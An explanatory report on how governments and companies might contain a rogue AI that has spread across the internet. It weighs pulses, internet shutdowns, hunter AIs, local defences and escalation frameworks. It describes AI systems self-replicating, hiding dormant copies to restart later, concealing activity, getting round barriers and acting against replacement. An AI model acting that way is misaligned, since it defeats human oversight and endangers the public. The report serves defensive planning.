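The pulse could easily harm people more than it harms the AI. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might wreck the power grid and spare many of the computers. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power would probably be better wherever the targets are known.

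### An internet shutdown

The second measure is meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- The largest network operators could stop directing traffic to one another. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- The operators of the internet's central directory, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch it off. Most of these operators are American, but stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
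- Crews could disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry the traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, besides private and satellite links.

Disconnecting the busiest exchanges and cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. The effect on an AI would depend on how much data it needs to send. Suppose a copy of the model takes up one terabyte, and a partial shutdown cuts the available speed from 1,000 megabits a second to 10. Sending a copy would then take more than nine days instead of just over two hours. But a 1,000-byte instruction would still take less than a thousandth of a second at the lower speed. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the spread of new copies while existing ones continued to coordinate.

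Payments, public safety services, traffic control and some industrial control systems also depend on the internet, so a shutdown could do severe harm. Vermeer considers shutting down the directory more practical than the other two methods, but doubts that it would stop a capable AI. Even a complete shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI in place, and people would have to coordinate to remove them without the internet.

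### AI against AI

Vermeer's third measure is to release specialised AI programs. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The hunter and the vermin would both have to break into computers and adapt at least as well as the rogue AI. Developers might make the hunter safer by restricting what it can do, but then it might lose to the rogue AI. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin after the crisis, though the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The hunter would have one advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power.

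If they worked as intended, these programs would do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown. But vermin that used up the processing power of a hospital's server or a plant's SCADA system could cause the failure they were meant to prevent. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

He also suggests combining the measures, for example by releasing AI tools before restricting the internet. The order matters because a shutdown would stop the tools from spreading. It could also stop operators from recalling the tools if the off switch depends on an internet connection.

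Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning coordinated local, regional and national responses in advance.

### Local measures

A local measure can be useful even if it doesn't reach every copy. The hypothetical water plant can disconnect its office network and run the pump from its PLC no matter who is attacking or how many copies exist elsewhere.

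| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating essential services | Keeps water, power and hospitals running | Some depend on outside systems |
| Denying computing power | Stops copies in data centres | Copies on private computers survive |
| Sharing indicators, such as stolen credentials and hostile addresses | Helps other owners find copies | The AI can change its methods |
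| Keeping emergency communications | Lets people coordinate | Few people may have the equipment |

Cloud companies can cut off the model's computing power by suspending the accounts running it, or by switching off the servers if they cannot identify those accounts. Shamir and colleagues found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical indicators was more useful than issuing broad warnings or staying silent. For example, water utilities could act within minutes if told which remote-access product the agents are exploiting.

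Together, local measures can also slow the spread. Suppose each copy makes three attempts to install itself on another computer before someone removes it, and every attempt would succeed without defences. If defences block 70 percent of attempts, each copy leaves an average of

3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9

new copies. After ten such rounds, 10,000 copies would have fallen to about 3,500. If defences block only 60 percent, each copy leaves 1.2 new ones, and the number grows to about 62,000. A modest improvement in ordinary security can therefore decide whether the AI spreads or dies out, although a capable AI would concentrate on the computers with the weakest defences.

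### Containment, neutralisation and resilience

Removing some copies of the AI is not enough if others remain dormant until the defenders reconnect. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone relaxes containment. Neutralisation resembles eradication after an ordinary intrusion, except that dormant copies could be on computers all over the world. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that divides its weights among household devices and leaves a program to restart it when the news reports that restrictions are ending.

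He sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single facility, such as one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. He also distinguishes deliberate resistance by an AI from accidental loss of control. Deliberate resistance calls for steps of increasing severity, but automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, may be able to stop an accidental loss of control.

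The July 2026 agents do not fit neatly into either category. Nobody had told them to attack, and their coordination was improvised, but they also kept looking for ways around barriers. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not yet cover how responders would tell the two categories apart. Responders would do better to start with a measure that works in both cases, such as suspending the servers that run the model.

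Resilience, the third part of the framework, is work done before an incident. Some of this work keeps recovery possible, such as requiring robots to get regular authorisation from equipment that people control, or fitting power plants with shutdown controls that software cannot override. The rest builds reserves of food, medicine and electricity so that containment does less harm.

Gruetzemacher argues that such reserves would make leaders more willing to act and might deter an AI from trying to take control. It is plausible that leaders would be more willing to act, though they might also act more quickly on a false alarm. The deterrence claim is speculative because it assumes that the AI weighs its chances and prefers waiting to taking a risk. Gruetzemacher himself notes that an AI that expects to be replaced might gamble.

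### When a shutdown disables the defenders

Drastic action can leave people with less control. An internet shutdown, for example, takes away the tools that defenders use to find and remove the AI. They would lose the ability to monitor and control their systems, much as Ukraine's power companies did, but because of a decision by their own side.

Suppose the AI has copies at 500 sites. With working networks, specialists can clean 50 sites a day, so the job takes ten days. In a shutdown, they have to travel and carry software by hand, and manage only ten sites a day, so it takes 50. If the shutdown does 4 units of harm a day, planners who assume the faster rate expect

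10 × 4 = 40 units,

but the real total is

50 × 4 = 200 units.

Ending the shutdown after ten days would leave 400 sites uncleaned, and the AI could spread again. The government would then have accepted the harm of a shutdown that contained the AI but did not neutralise it.

The harm from shutdowns can build up, as it could at a hospital. In an internet shutdown the hospital still has power, but it may be unable to order medicines or receive test results from an outside laboratory. If its medicines last 14 days, it can get through a ten-day shutdown but not a 50-day one. If the government also cuts the power, the hospital needs fuel for its generators. The fuel supplier's pumps and telephones may not be working either, so the ventilators could fail even if the AI never interfered with the hospital.

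A shutdown can still be right if copies of the AI are spreading faster than owners can isolate their systems. It would do less harm if it covered one region, had a time limit, and left a separate network for hospitals and responders. Somebody would have to build and test that network beforehand. It would also need strict limits on what can connect to it, or the AI could use it too.

Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage needed to justify each class of measure should roughly equal the damage the measure would do. This helps guard against overreaction, but leaders need to estimate the harm they can still prevent, and damage already done is a poor guide to that. If an AI has done 300 units of harm and would do only 20 more, a shutdown that does 200 units of harm is a mistake.

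### Who acts, and when to escalate

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It advises governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who report problems.

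Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when controls have failed and harm is widespread. The signs of Level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July 2026 incident arguably had both, yet the companies involved stopped the agents without a national emergency. Governments should therefore base the decision to act on both an AI's behaviour and whether anyone can stop every copy. The table shows one way to do this, using Gruetzemacher's classes.

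| Situation | Who leads | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One operator can stop every copy | The operator | Source shutdown (Class 0) |
| The operator is unknown, and copies run in one data centre | The data centre's owner | Suspend the servers and preserve evidence (Class 0) |
| Copies run at many companies, and nobody can stop them all | National government, with cloud and network companies | Deny computing power and isolate essential services (Class 1) |
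| Essential services are failing in several countries despite these steps | Heads of government | Limited regional disconnections first (Class 1), with Class 2 only as a last resort |

Governments would need legal authority for the actions in the last two rows before a crisis. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, says the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about legal authority unresolved. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but says no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

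Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that countries draft agreements for particular kinds of crisis in advance, so that they can respond without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. It also recommends diplomatic back channels and networks of technical experts. Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand. Chinese officials may have reasons to want one too. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

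Even with a channel in place, if Washington told Beijing that a rogue AI was attacking both countries, Beijing might suspect a cover story. Evidence would be more convincing if China could check it for itself. For example, the United States could share cryptographic hashes of the model's files for China to compare with hashes of files on its own compromised computers. A match would show that the same model was attacking both countries, but not whether somebody had released it on purpose.
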